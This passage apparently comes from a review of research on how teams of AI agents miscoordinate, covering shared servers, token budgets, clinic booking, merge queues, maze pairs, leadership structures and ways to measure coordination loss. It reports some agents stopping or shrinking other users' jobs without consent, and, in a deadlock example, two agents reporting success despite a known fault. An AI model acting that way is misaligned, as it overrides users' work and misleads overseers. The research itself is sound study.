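Agents can also leave capacity unused while their own jobs fail. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested recent models on two simulated servers. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one last chance to get a job done. Server A could do six jobs and server B two, so if *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, they completed

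min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

jobs. Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight. The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request at A, which was correct and useful. Nearly all the agents running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then chose A, completing about six jobs and leaving B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's agents leaned towards the smaller server and completed 4.88.

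Each agent had instructions to complete its own job, but even a selfish agent would have avoided the crowd at A, because with the other eight there it had a six-in-nine chance of success at A and was certain to succeed at B. The agents received identical information and couldn't see one another's choices, so they faced the same problem as in the job game. If each had independently chosen A with a probability of about 74 per cent, the nine would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

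Ezaki and colleagues then put a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. Both versions of the test used the same set of numbers overall, but in one version all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other they received different ones.

| Average jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
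| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Across all groups, the agents chose server A about equally often whether their numbers matched or differed, but when the numbers matched, whole groups tended to choose the same server. The method isn't reliable for every model, because Haiku's agents chose A whatever their number and Luna's almost always did.

Mixing models may not have the same benefit. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), using different models and letting agents learn from experience both made overload more common when agents knew neither the capacity of a scarce resource nor how many others wanted it. Differences among agents help if they spread demand to match the capacity, and different habits of reasoning don't necessarily do that.

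### Separate users with one budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different users but draw on one resource. The users had separate goals, and the agents had no shared goal. The resource was too small to satisfy everyone in full, though the requests left room for compromise. Across 77 scenarios in four environments, the study compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with two kinds of team in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could message one another in peer-to-peer teams but not in silent teams.

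In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running jobs on a language model. In one, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Nadia had 40 tests for a launch review on Monday, and Viktor had 10 experiments for a paper. Omar's 40 routine checks could be cut, and Rosa's large build could wait until Friday. A sensible plan could finish all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments for 99 million tokens.

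All the jobs started automatically, and at their planned rates they would use 320,000 tokens a minute. If the agents did nothing, the budget would run out after a little over five hours, with each user's work about a third done. To avoid wasting the budget, the agents had to stop some jobs early, including jobs their own users wanted.

Teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value when working peer to peer, 64 per cent with a coordinator, and 7 per cent when silent. The corresponding figures for teams of Claude Sonnet 5 were 12, 32 and 2 per cent.

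The conflict between users can't explain all of this loss. Nadia and Viktor are in conflict over who gets the tokens, since one gains what the other loses, but tokens spent on jobs that never finish help nobody. Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams' lower scores were especially associated with this kind of spending.

The share of agents that ever acted also fell as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios differed between team sizes, but the result is consistent with the researchers' view that no agent took responsibility for the whole budget.

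Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Teams of GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 teams did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 teams never did. Another model judged whether an agent had consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that stops a less important job may be helping the group, but the job's owner might reasonably object.

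The researchers then added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the team without a lead, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In groups of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by their value for the resources they used even beat the coordinator. That comparison is uneven, though, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

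### A merge queue, a clinic and a group order

Peer-to-peer teams also did worse than coordinators in the other three environments. The table shows results for two of them. The merge-queue figures are shares of the best possible value. The clinic figures are shares of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
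|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the merge queue, four users each wanted a pull request fixed, tested and merged before a release deadline, but the one or two machines that ran the tests couldn't handle all four in time. In the hardest of the three scenarios, the work needed 130 minutes on a single machine and only 105 were available. The best plan was to drop the least important request immediately. For any two requests the teams merged, they merged the more valuable one first only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the coordinators.

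Adding a lead without further guidance lowered results in the hardest scenario, from 65 to 38 per cent for Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 per cent for Sonnet 5. Teams averaged 97 per cent across the three scenarios when the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead immediately dropped the last request. Opus 5 agents did about as well with just the order and no lead, and so did Sonnet 5 agents with the order and an instruction to drop the last request. Adding that instruction to the order lowered Opus 5's results. These trials had only about five runs per scenario, so small differences mean little.

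The clinic's calendar was full, so to see an urgent patient the same day, an agent had to move a routine appointment, rebook that patient and tell them about the change. Each of the 17 to 52 callers had a separate agent. The researchers ran 24 scenarios. In half of them, a patient gave all the facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over several calls.

Some teams did much worse when the facts about a patient were scattered. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team succeeded for 56.9 per cent of patients when the facts were scattered and 92.8 per cent when each patient gave them all at once. The coordinator's figures were 92.6 and 96.8 per cent. Opus 5's team did about equally badly either way. In 80 per cent of the scattered cases where Opus 5's team failed, some agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still had no timely appointment. Opus 5's agents often booked a later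 day instead of moving another patient, while Sonnet 5's tended to offer a waiting list or advice.

Letting agents message each other didn't help much in the clinic. Silent teams matched or beat peer-to-peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded for 81.0 per cent of patients, compared with 69.5 per cent for peer-to-peer teams. The agents shared patient notes and a calendar, so even silent teams could pass on information.

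The Opus 5 team rose to 95.3 per cent and the Sonnet 5 team to 91.8 per cent, both above their coordinators, after agents received new instructions to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers such as relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. Much of the shortfall therefore came from how agents applied the clinic's rules, so the clinic is weaker evidence of miscoordination than the token budget.

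In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a shared meal, reservation or trip for groups of 4, 8 or 16 people. One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a team succeeded if the final order respected it. Teams with a coordinator succeeded about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams.

The main problem was timing. In at least 94 per cent of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. Orders respected the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the agent had read it and 19 to 36 per cent when it hadn't. In about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request.

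Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes to see which remedies worked. Some failures disappear by luck on a second try, so the plain rerun is the right comparison:

| Failed episodes that succeeded when rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Software blocks the order until the agent reads its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
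| The block, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The researchers plan to release the budget, clinic and personal-assistant environments as MAMUBench, a set of 74 scenarios for testing agents that serve different users. Running each scenario once with a peer-to-peer team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, more than most researchers can afford.

### Quotas and priority rules

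If a program enforces a monthly quota of 10 tonnes per agent, the five agents can't overfish a full lake, even if they misjudge the sustainable catch or one another. But if disease cuts the stock to 80 tonnes and the agents still take 10 each, the stock will be 60 tonnes at the start of the next month and 20 at the start of the month after, and the lake will soon be empty.

Limiting the harvest to half of the current stock stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. With 80 tonnes in the lake, the agents take 40 and the remaining 40 doubles back to 80. A better rule is to leave at least 50 tonnes every month. With 80 tonnes in the lake, the agents share 30, and the remaining 50 doubles to fill the lake by the next month. With only 40 tonnes, they take nothing. This rule requires someone to measure the stock and announce each month's quota before anyone fishes.

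Equal quotas work badly when a partly finished job is worthless. If the four researchers each got 25 million tokens, Nadia and Omar could each finish 13 of their 40 jobs, Viktor could finish 4 of 10, and Rosa's share would cover little more than a quarter of a 90-million-token build. A priority rule instead gives tokens to the most important work first, until the budget runs out. Some users then get nothing, which is easier to accept if they find out early enough to make other plans. Somebody also has to set the order. In the merge queue, the release manager set it after the agents had done badly at working it out themselves.

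A rule that covers only some agents can make matters worse. Ezaki and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a random number from 0 to 1 and told those with numbers below 0.22 to use the smaller server, leaving the rest free to choose. Haiku's groups improved from 6.00 to 7.33 completed jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the agents that were free to choose also went to the smaller server. When the rule also sent everyone else to the larger server, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. The average still fell short of eight because the number of agents assigned to the smaller server varied by chance.

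Agents can also write their own rules, as Ostrom's communities did. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents running a GovSim fishery could vote for laws that fined excessive catches, moved resources between agents or removed a member. When fish were plentiful, being able to pass laws raised the chance of all five surviving by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed everyone. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those laws down.

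## Do stronger models, more messages or a leader prevent it?

Some remedies, such as a version check for lost updates, work on only one kind of failure. Stronger models, a leader or more messages might work on all kinds. Each prevents some failures, but the overhead of a leader or extra messages can outweigh the benefit, and a strong model can still coordinate poorly with other agents.

### Stronger models

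Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested whether models that can solve a problem alone can also solve it with a partner. For *The Collaboration Gap* (2026), they gave 32 models small text mazes of six by six squares, with a shortest route of about 7 to 9 steps. Each model tried the mazes in three ways:

1. alone, with the whole map
2. alone, with two copies of the map that each hid about half the squares but together showed everything
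3. paired with a copy of itself, with one of the half-hidden maps each

The paired agents had up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents end *b* steps from the goal, they score (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

Working alone, half the models were nearly perfect when given the whole map, and about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two maps. Almost all did worse with a partner than alone. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88, pairs of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.55, and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39. Stronger models were usually better partners, but Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini.

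One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because they read coordinates differently. The first gave each position as row then column, and the second took it as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mistake at the outset.

These models are now out of date: the strongest were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others from 2025. The best evidence that newer models coordinate better comes from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote programs to play common-payoff games with unfamiliar partners. A model could test its program only against a copy of that program. The researchers then paired the program with one that the same model had written in a separate run.

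The table shows average scores in one version of Yokai, a cooperative card game. In 25 games, pairs of people averaged 5.7.

| Model that wrote the program | Playing with its own copy | Playing with a separately written program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Programs that learn only by playing with copies of themselves often develop habits that no other partner shares. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs trained this way scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with unfamiliar partners. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 with their own copies and 172 with unfamiliar partners.

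Hayler and colleagues had earlier found that older models such as GPT-5.2 wrote poor programs even for simpler games. But those models had only one attempt, while the newer ones could test and revise their work, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone. The newer models also had a full description of the game and knew that they had to work with an unfamiliar partner, whereas neither agent in the price program knew that there was anything to coordinate. Overcooked V2 also gives the two players different roles, which breaks the kind of tie that made GPT-6.1 Sol's agents crowd onto one server.

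Long jobs with many connected parts remain difficult. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 such tasks in business operations and software engineering. A typical task has five substantial parts, some of which need results from others or change the same records. The paper compares a single agent with four systems for running teams. The table shows the average share of a task's goals that each system achieved and, in brackets, how many of the 48 tasks it finished.

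| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7% (2) | 21.9% (3) |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% (3) | 23.9% (2) |
| Superagent | 9.7% (1) | 7.7% (0) |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% (0) | 7.6% (0) |
| AOrchestra | 5.4% (0) | 6.0% (0) |

Only Meta-Team outperformed the single agent overall, and it had first adjusted its teams on separate practice tasks. With GPT-6 Luna, it scored much higher than the single agent on project tasks (42.7 against 26.1 per cent) but much lower on finance (12.1 against 21.1 per cent). Superagent did better than the single agent on developer tools (25.0 against 18.5 per cent) but worse overall. AOrchestra was very slightly ahead in one category, and Magentic-One was ahead in none. Each system tried each task only once per model, so a difference of one finished task means little.

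Some of the failures were clearly miscoordination. In a market task, AOrchestra's agents produced allocations and inspections that were each internally consistent, but 39 of the 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations. But the tasks were also hard for the single agent, which finished at most three. When Chen and colleagues checked links between parts in nine business tasks, Meta-Team running on DeepSeek-Flash had satisfied 35.6 per cent of the links. Another 8.9 per cent were inconsistent, and 55.6 per cent were missing a required result.

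GPT-6 Luna is recent but weaker than OpenAI's Astra models, so these results don't show how the strongest models would do.

### A leader or a team of equals

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- agents that worked separately, with their answers simply joined together
- a leader that divided the work and checked the results
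- peers that discussed the task until they agreed
- a hybrid with both a leader and messages between peers

The April 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Every combination had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. Here are the average success rates on five of the six benchmarks:

| | Single agent | Team with a leader | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
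| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, a leader lowered the success rate from 34.4 to 27.8 per cent.

Financial analysis gained the most because it divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages between agents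 used tokens they needed for the task.

A leader was therefore not always better than discussion among peers. But mistakes such as misread messages and clashing assignments were less common with a leader (1.8 per cent) than among peers (3.2 per cent) or in the hybrid (12.4 per cent). The agents' work was also less similar under a leader than among peers, which suggests less duplication. The leader didn't have to be the strongest model. In web research, teams with strong workers and a weak leader did better than teams with weak workers and a strong leader.

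Agents that shared no messages and had no leader did worst in planning, where they succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time. Nobody could correct their mistakes before the system combined their answers.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. If so, stronger models will make teams unnecessary for more and more tasks. But the threshold is rough. Peers helped slightly with office tasks, even though a single agent was already well above the threshold, and a leader hardly helped with web research, where a single agent was well below it. The researchers' formula picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates.

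The token budget also put teams at a heavy disadvantage. It averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so even a short discussion left far fewer tokens for the work. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, allowed between 5 and 15 million tokens per task. The models Kim and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have also since been superseded.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared team designs without fixing the number of tokens they used. Its test framework, BenchAgent, gave every design the same model, tools, scoring and method of counting tokens. With GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, a single agent correctly answered 76.7 per cent of 3,302 problems. EvoAgent, a design that revises its agents' prompts as it works, reached 79.7 per cent. The other five designs scored between 67.9 and 74.9 per cent, and one used more than four times as many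 tokens as the single agent.

Discussion sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In 371 arithmetic problems from the most expensive design, 36 answers changed from right to wrong between the first agent's reply and the final result, and only 6 from wrong to right.

In a separate trial, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, created agents and assigned their roles as it worked. Using GPT-4.1, it solved 110 of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of research and tool use. The best of Fu and colleagues' other teams solved 77, and the single agent solved 62. Claude Code also used about a ninth as many tokens as the single agent. This suggests that creating a team to suit each task works better than using a fixed one. But Claude Code ran under different limits and was not also tested as a single agent, so the advantage may come from the tool rather than the teamwork.

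Many of these tests provide little evidence about miscoordination because their tasks give agents few chances to interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues examined 50 tasks from GAIA and 50 from the software-repair benchmark that Kim and colleagues used. In each set, 98 per cent of the tasks consisted of a single line of work or mostly consecutive steps. A leader helps more when agents share something that none of them is managing. With the shared token budget, for instance, every kind of team lead improved the result.

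*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that total token use kept rising as teams of agents building web applications grew, although tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. That team size does not necessarily produce the best application.

### When a message helps

A message helps when it commits the sender to something the receiver can check, and the receiver reads it before acting. For example, "I'm taking job A" settles the job game if the other agent hasn't chosen yet, but "Let's divide the work sensibly" doesn't, because the sender could still take either job.

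In the maze experiment, o3 opened by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top-left corner, listing every square on its map and asking about particular hidden squares. Its partner could compare each statement with its own map. GPT-4.1 mini opened by explaining the symbols and suggesting that they share information about nearby squares, but it proposed no coordinates. When these two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did.

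Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write the opening message and had a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini take over. That message substantially improved the pair's result, even though o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less. By then the weaker agents were already writing vaguely, and o3 tended to copy them.

Whether messages help depends on their timing and content. Three rounds of messages before anyone moved prevented deadlock among the philosophers, but one round sent along with the moves did not. Khatua and colleagues' coding agents used messages to avoid textual conflicts but finished no more tasks, because they agreed on which lines to edit without agreeing on how the code should behave.

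A commitment also does little to prevent miscoordination if nobody checks that it was kept. In one software task from Chen and colleagues, a planning agent wrote a command that relied on a function another agent was supposed to supply. The other agent never wrote the function, so the command failed.

Other messages mostly use up the budget, because agents must reread the conversation as it grows. If each message has *K* tokens and the conversation has *T* turns, an agent rereads *K*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens per turn on average. For 50 messages of 200 tokens, which contain 10,000 tokens of text, that is 4,900 tokens per turn, or 245,000 in total. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the hybrid teams took 44 turns on average, compared with 28 for teams with a leader, and were no more successful.

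In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, communication generally helped agents that each saw only part of the scene, but it gave them only some of the advantage of having all the information in one place. Average success also fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four.

### Training models to cooperate

Developers mostly train models to complete tasks alone, so training them in teams might improve coordination more than making them stronger in general. CooperBench has released a model for this purpose, *cooperator-qwen35-35b-a3b-sft*, which is a further-trained version of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model's page links to 792 cooperation examples but gives no test results, so it is unclear whether the training worked. CooperBench has also published records of agents doing coding tasks alone and in pairs, which others could use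 for training.

The group has since trained smaller models. Featherless' *Qwen3.5-9B-cooperdata-bridge-midtrain-32k* describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained on cooperation data. Featherless' *Qwen3.5 9B opd self* notes that evaluation results for another of the group's models are still missing.

Other training experiments report gains, though on narrower skills. *CoEvoke* (2026) introduced recoverable problems while teams were working, so that the records would contain more examples of agents checking and correcting one another. It then trained only the agent that judged the others' work. Success on a set of hard planning problems rose from 35.4 to 42.1 per cent. Training an agent to verify software changes raised its results by 7.6 to 9.4 points. These agents got better at catching mistakes, which is useful after a merge, but they didn't learn to avoid clashing.

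*CoRe-Code* (2026) comes closer to coordination. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train an agent to write plans that other agents turned into code. For all three small models tested, the plans helped the other agents steadily more as training went on.

In *CollabBench*, trained models were 19.5 per cent more efficient than the originals in cooperative household and cooking games, where they had to adapt to partners with a range of personalities. None of these experiments shows that a model trained to cooperate will avoid semantic conflicts with an agent whose work it can't see.

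### Large teams that succeeded

Large teams have nevertheless produced important results. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in three dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

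According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI started an unreleased model on all the remaining prize problems on 1 September. The work cost "millions of dollars". The result is strong evidence against the view that coordination overhead always makes large teams fail. But it doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed, since the model was also much stronger than GPT-6 Astra and there was no comparison with a smaller team.

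Mathematics does suit large teams in one respect. Agents can try many approaches at once, and one agent's failed attempt doesn't damage another's. Once an agent proves an intermediate result, the others can check it and build on it without knowing how the agent found it.

The 16 agents that built a C compiler and the 45 that searched for security flaws show more clearly how to divide work. Both teams had many separate pieces of work and a reliable way to check each one, though the compiler's engineer had to create some of the pieces. The swarms that built a fantasy game had no reliable way to check whether the parts worked together, and their games were poor even when most of the changes merged.

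### Which failures each remedy reaches

The evidence supports different remedies for different failures:

| | Stronger models | More messages | A leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Little help when identical agents face the same choice | Help if agents claim jobs before starting | Helps by giving each job to one agent |
| Overwritten or broken changes | Help with merging, but can't reveal work an agent hasn't seen | Reduce textual conflicts more than semantic ones | Helps if it knows how the parts depend on one another |
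| Deadlock | Help unevenly from model to model | Help if agents settle the order before acting | Helps if it sets one order for everybody, but can itself stall |
| Exhausted resources | Help agents work out a safe limit | Help agents agree on one | Helps by looking after the total |

Of the three, a leader addresses the widest range of coordination failures, but it suits work that can be divided and adds overhead to other work. A team with a leader also still needs version checks, because the leader's instructions don't stop an agent from saving an old copy of a file over a newer one.

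None of these remedies reliably catches a conflict that nobody suspects. A stronger agent B could still have written the bulk update without clearing a cache it had never seen, and it wouldn't have known to ask about the cache. A leader that didn't know the two jobs were connected could still have assigned them to different agents. A test that looks up a price, updates it in bulk and looks it up again would have found the fault in the merged program.

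## How can the loss be measured when every agent did as told?

Grading the agents one at a time can miss the whole loss, because each may pass. It makes more sense to score the joint outcome against what the same agents could have achieved. Lyu and colleagues recorded an example in the job that deadlocked under ordinary locking. Agent A had to repair services running a faulty version of some software, while agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them. When the job ran without locks, agent A listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and agent B copied the service before agent A repaired it, so the copy kept the fault. Agent A noticed the copy in its closing check but decided that it was outside its job, and both agents reported success.

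If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. The loss is the difference between that result, which the same two agents could have achieved, and the actual one, even though neither agent reasoned badly. Possibly nobody would have noticed the wrong version until the next release, when the copy would start to receive real traffic.

### Five measures of a single run

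Suppose four agents share a list of 20 tickets, each requesting a small fix that takes one unit of work, or one hour. Together the agents do 20 units, but five duplicate other agents' fixes and agents later overwrite three more, so 12 fixes survive. The team takes six hours from start to finish, or 24 agent-hours, of which the agents spend 20 working and four waiting for one another. A single agent with the same budget of 20 units gets 18 tickets right and two wrong.

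| Measure | Formula | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination gap | (single agent's result − team's result) / single agent's result | (18 − 12)/18 = 33% |
| Share of the best feasible joint plan | team's result / best possible result | 12/20 = 60% |
| Redundant work | units that repeat other agents' work / all units | 5/20 = 25% |
| Work lost to overwriting | units that other agents erase / all units | 3/20 = 15% |
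| Time blocked | total waiting time / (number of agents × length of run) | 4/24 = 17% |

The team wasted eight units but finished only six fewer tickets than the single agent, because the single agent also wasted two. The best plan gives each agent five different tickets, so all 20 could be finished, and the team finished 60 per cent of that number. But if the two tickets that the single agent got wrong are too hard for any of the four, no plan can finish more than 18, and the team's share of the possible total rises to 67 per cent.

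Measures of waste need counting rules. If two agents fix the same ticket and one version overwrites the other, the wasted unit should count only once. The rules also need to cover which repeats were useful. According to *Stateless Language Agents*, one of the two agents that built the same XML feature later noticed the duplication and filed its version as an independent confirmation. A simple rule is to count a repeat as redundant unless somebody planned it as a check beforehand.

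The time agents spend blocked gives more detail than a deadlock rate, which depends on when the experimenter declares a run stuck. Yang and colleagues would also count how often agents' actions conflict, how often they resolve those conflicts, and how much work gets done when many agents compete for the same state.

Researchers express the coordination gap either in percentage points or as a proportion. Khatua and colleagues' results for GPT-5 on CooperBench show a gap of 20 points, which is 42 per cent of the single agent's success rate. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer a ratio they call collaboration gain, which is the team's result divided by the best result a single agent can get with the same total resources. In the ticket example this ratio is 12/18, or 0.67, and the proportional gap is one minus the ratio. A ratio above 1 means the team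 beat the single agent.

The team and the single agent must use the same resources, or the benefit of extra computing will look like good teamwork. If the four agents had used 80 units to finish 18 tickets, they would have equalled the single agent only by doing four times as much work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a practical way to match resources: save versions of the single agent's program as it works, then compare the team's program with the last version that took no more resources to produce. In four of six comparisons in the paper, no version of the single agent's program scored as well as the team's final program, so the gap can be negative.

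An average gap can also hide large differences between tasks. In Chacón Sartori's experiment with small program components, the two agents did better than the single agent on 13.7 per cent of tasks, though they did much worse overall. On those tasks, the way the experiment forced them to store data happened to suit the tests.

### Separating miscoordination from incompetence

A team can score badly because it coordinates badly, because its agents are weak or because the task is impossible. Researchers separate these causes by running the task under other conditions:

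| Condition | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Each agent does its own part alone | Whether the agents can do the parts |
| One agent does everything | Whether the parts can succeed together, and what dividing the work costs |
| A team works without messages | What the agents achieve from what they can see |
| A team works with messages | What messages add or cost, compared with the silent team |
| Agents act at random | Whether the agents' choices beat chance |

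Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested coding agents on 155 pairs of requests that could have come from different developers. In 85 pairs, both requests needed changes to the same code, and merging two separate solutions didn't work. In the other 70, the agents had to agree on how their code would connect, for example whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

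| | Changes to the same code | Code that must connect |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests and the tests | 98% | 100% |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The first row shows that nearly all the pairs were possible. In the second row, 38 and 14 per cent of attempts failed with only one agent at work, so poor coordination didn't cause those failures. The further drop of 46 and 29 points came from dividing the work between agents that didn't know about each other. Weak coding can't explain much of this drop, because each agent generally passed the tests for its own request.

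Xia and colleagues merged the code from the agents' solo runs, which also rules out the possibility that the agents wrote worse code the second time.

A control condition can introduce its own fault. In the clinic experiment, only GPT-5.6 Terra's team seemed to benefit from messages, by 3.2 percentage points. But the software that Paliskara and colleagues used removed an agent for the rest of a run after five empty replies in a row, which happened in 118 of Terra's 120 runs without messages. Among the 1,045 urgent patients whose facts arrived over several calls, at least 63 called back and reached a removed agent, and none of them got an appointment in time. They make up 6 per cent of the patients in half of the scenarios, or about 3 per cent overall, so the removal rule may account for nearly all of the apparent benefit.

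### AgentWorld's measure of useful actions

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a team's effort contributed to its success. Their 100 main tasks take place in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents have 25 to 55 rounds to reach a goal. The agents have different skills and starting items, can't see one another's past actions, and coordinate by chat. In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. The staff needs five sticks and a bead, and a log makes four sticks, so the team has to gather at least two logs.

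A program checks whether the team succeeded. The researchers then build a graph that links each action to the later actions it made possible, counting every tool call and every chat message as one action:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting the staff.
2. The model works backwards round by round and marks any action that helped to make an already marked action possible. Crafting the sticks made the staff possible, and handing over the logs made the sticks possible.
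3. The researchers divide the number of marked actions by the number of all actions that all the agents took.

Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE) is the share of actions in a successful run that contributed. In one successful run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, which gives a CCE of 0.44. Failed runs score 0.

| | Tasks completed | CCE, all tasks | CCE, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
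| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.625 |

The last figure for DeepSeek comes from dividing its overall CCE by its success rate, while the researchers report the other three directly. All four models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of actions contributed even with the best model, and that DeepSeek's agents wasted nearly 88 per cent of theirs. These figures depend on scoring every failed run as 0. In successful runs, between 57 and 65 per cent of actions contributed, and the models differed little. The overall CCE is the success rate multiplied by the average CCE of successful runs, so most of the difference between models comes from their success rates. A team that fails at the last step gets the same score as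 one that does nothing. Gemini's teams met 71.5 per cent of the tasks' checkpoints on average, so their failed runs must have contained a good deal of useful work.

The score also depends on the model that judges the actions. That model is told to count any action that was even somewhat helpful, so CCE is an upper limit on useful effort. A person who labelled 84 actions agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of them. Three judge models ranked the four agent models in the same order, although Claude Haiku's score fell from 0.294 to 0.241 when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

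A high CCE doesn't mean the team chose a good plan. If five agents pass a log along a chain to the woodworker, every handover contributes, even though one handover would have been enough. AgentWorld also leaves out a common cause of miscoordination, which is agents acting at the same moment on the same old information, as the agents that overwrote one another's files did. In AgentWorld, the agents act in a fixed order, and each gets a fresh view of the game before its turn.

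Shu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash under several control conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team without messages, following a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Team with messages | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent that sees every message and coordinates | 60.0% |

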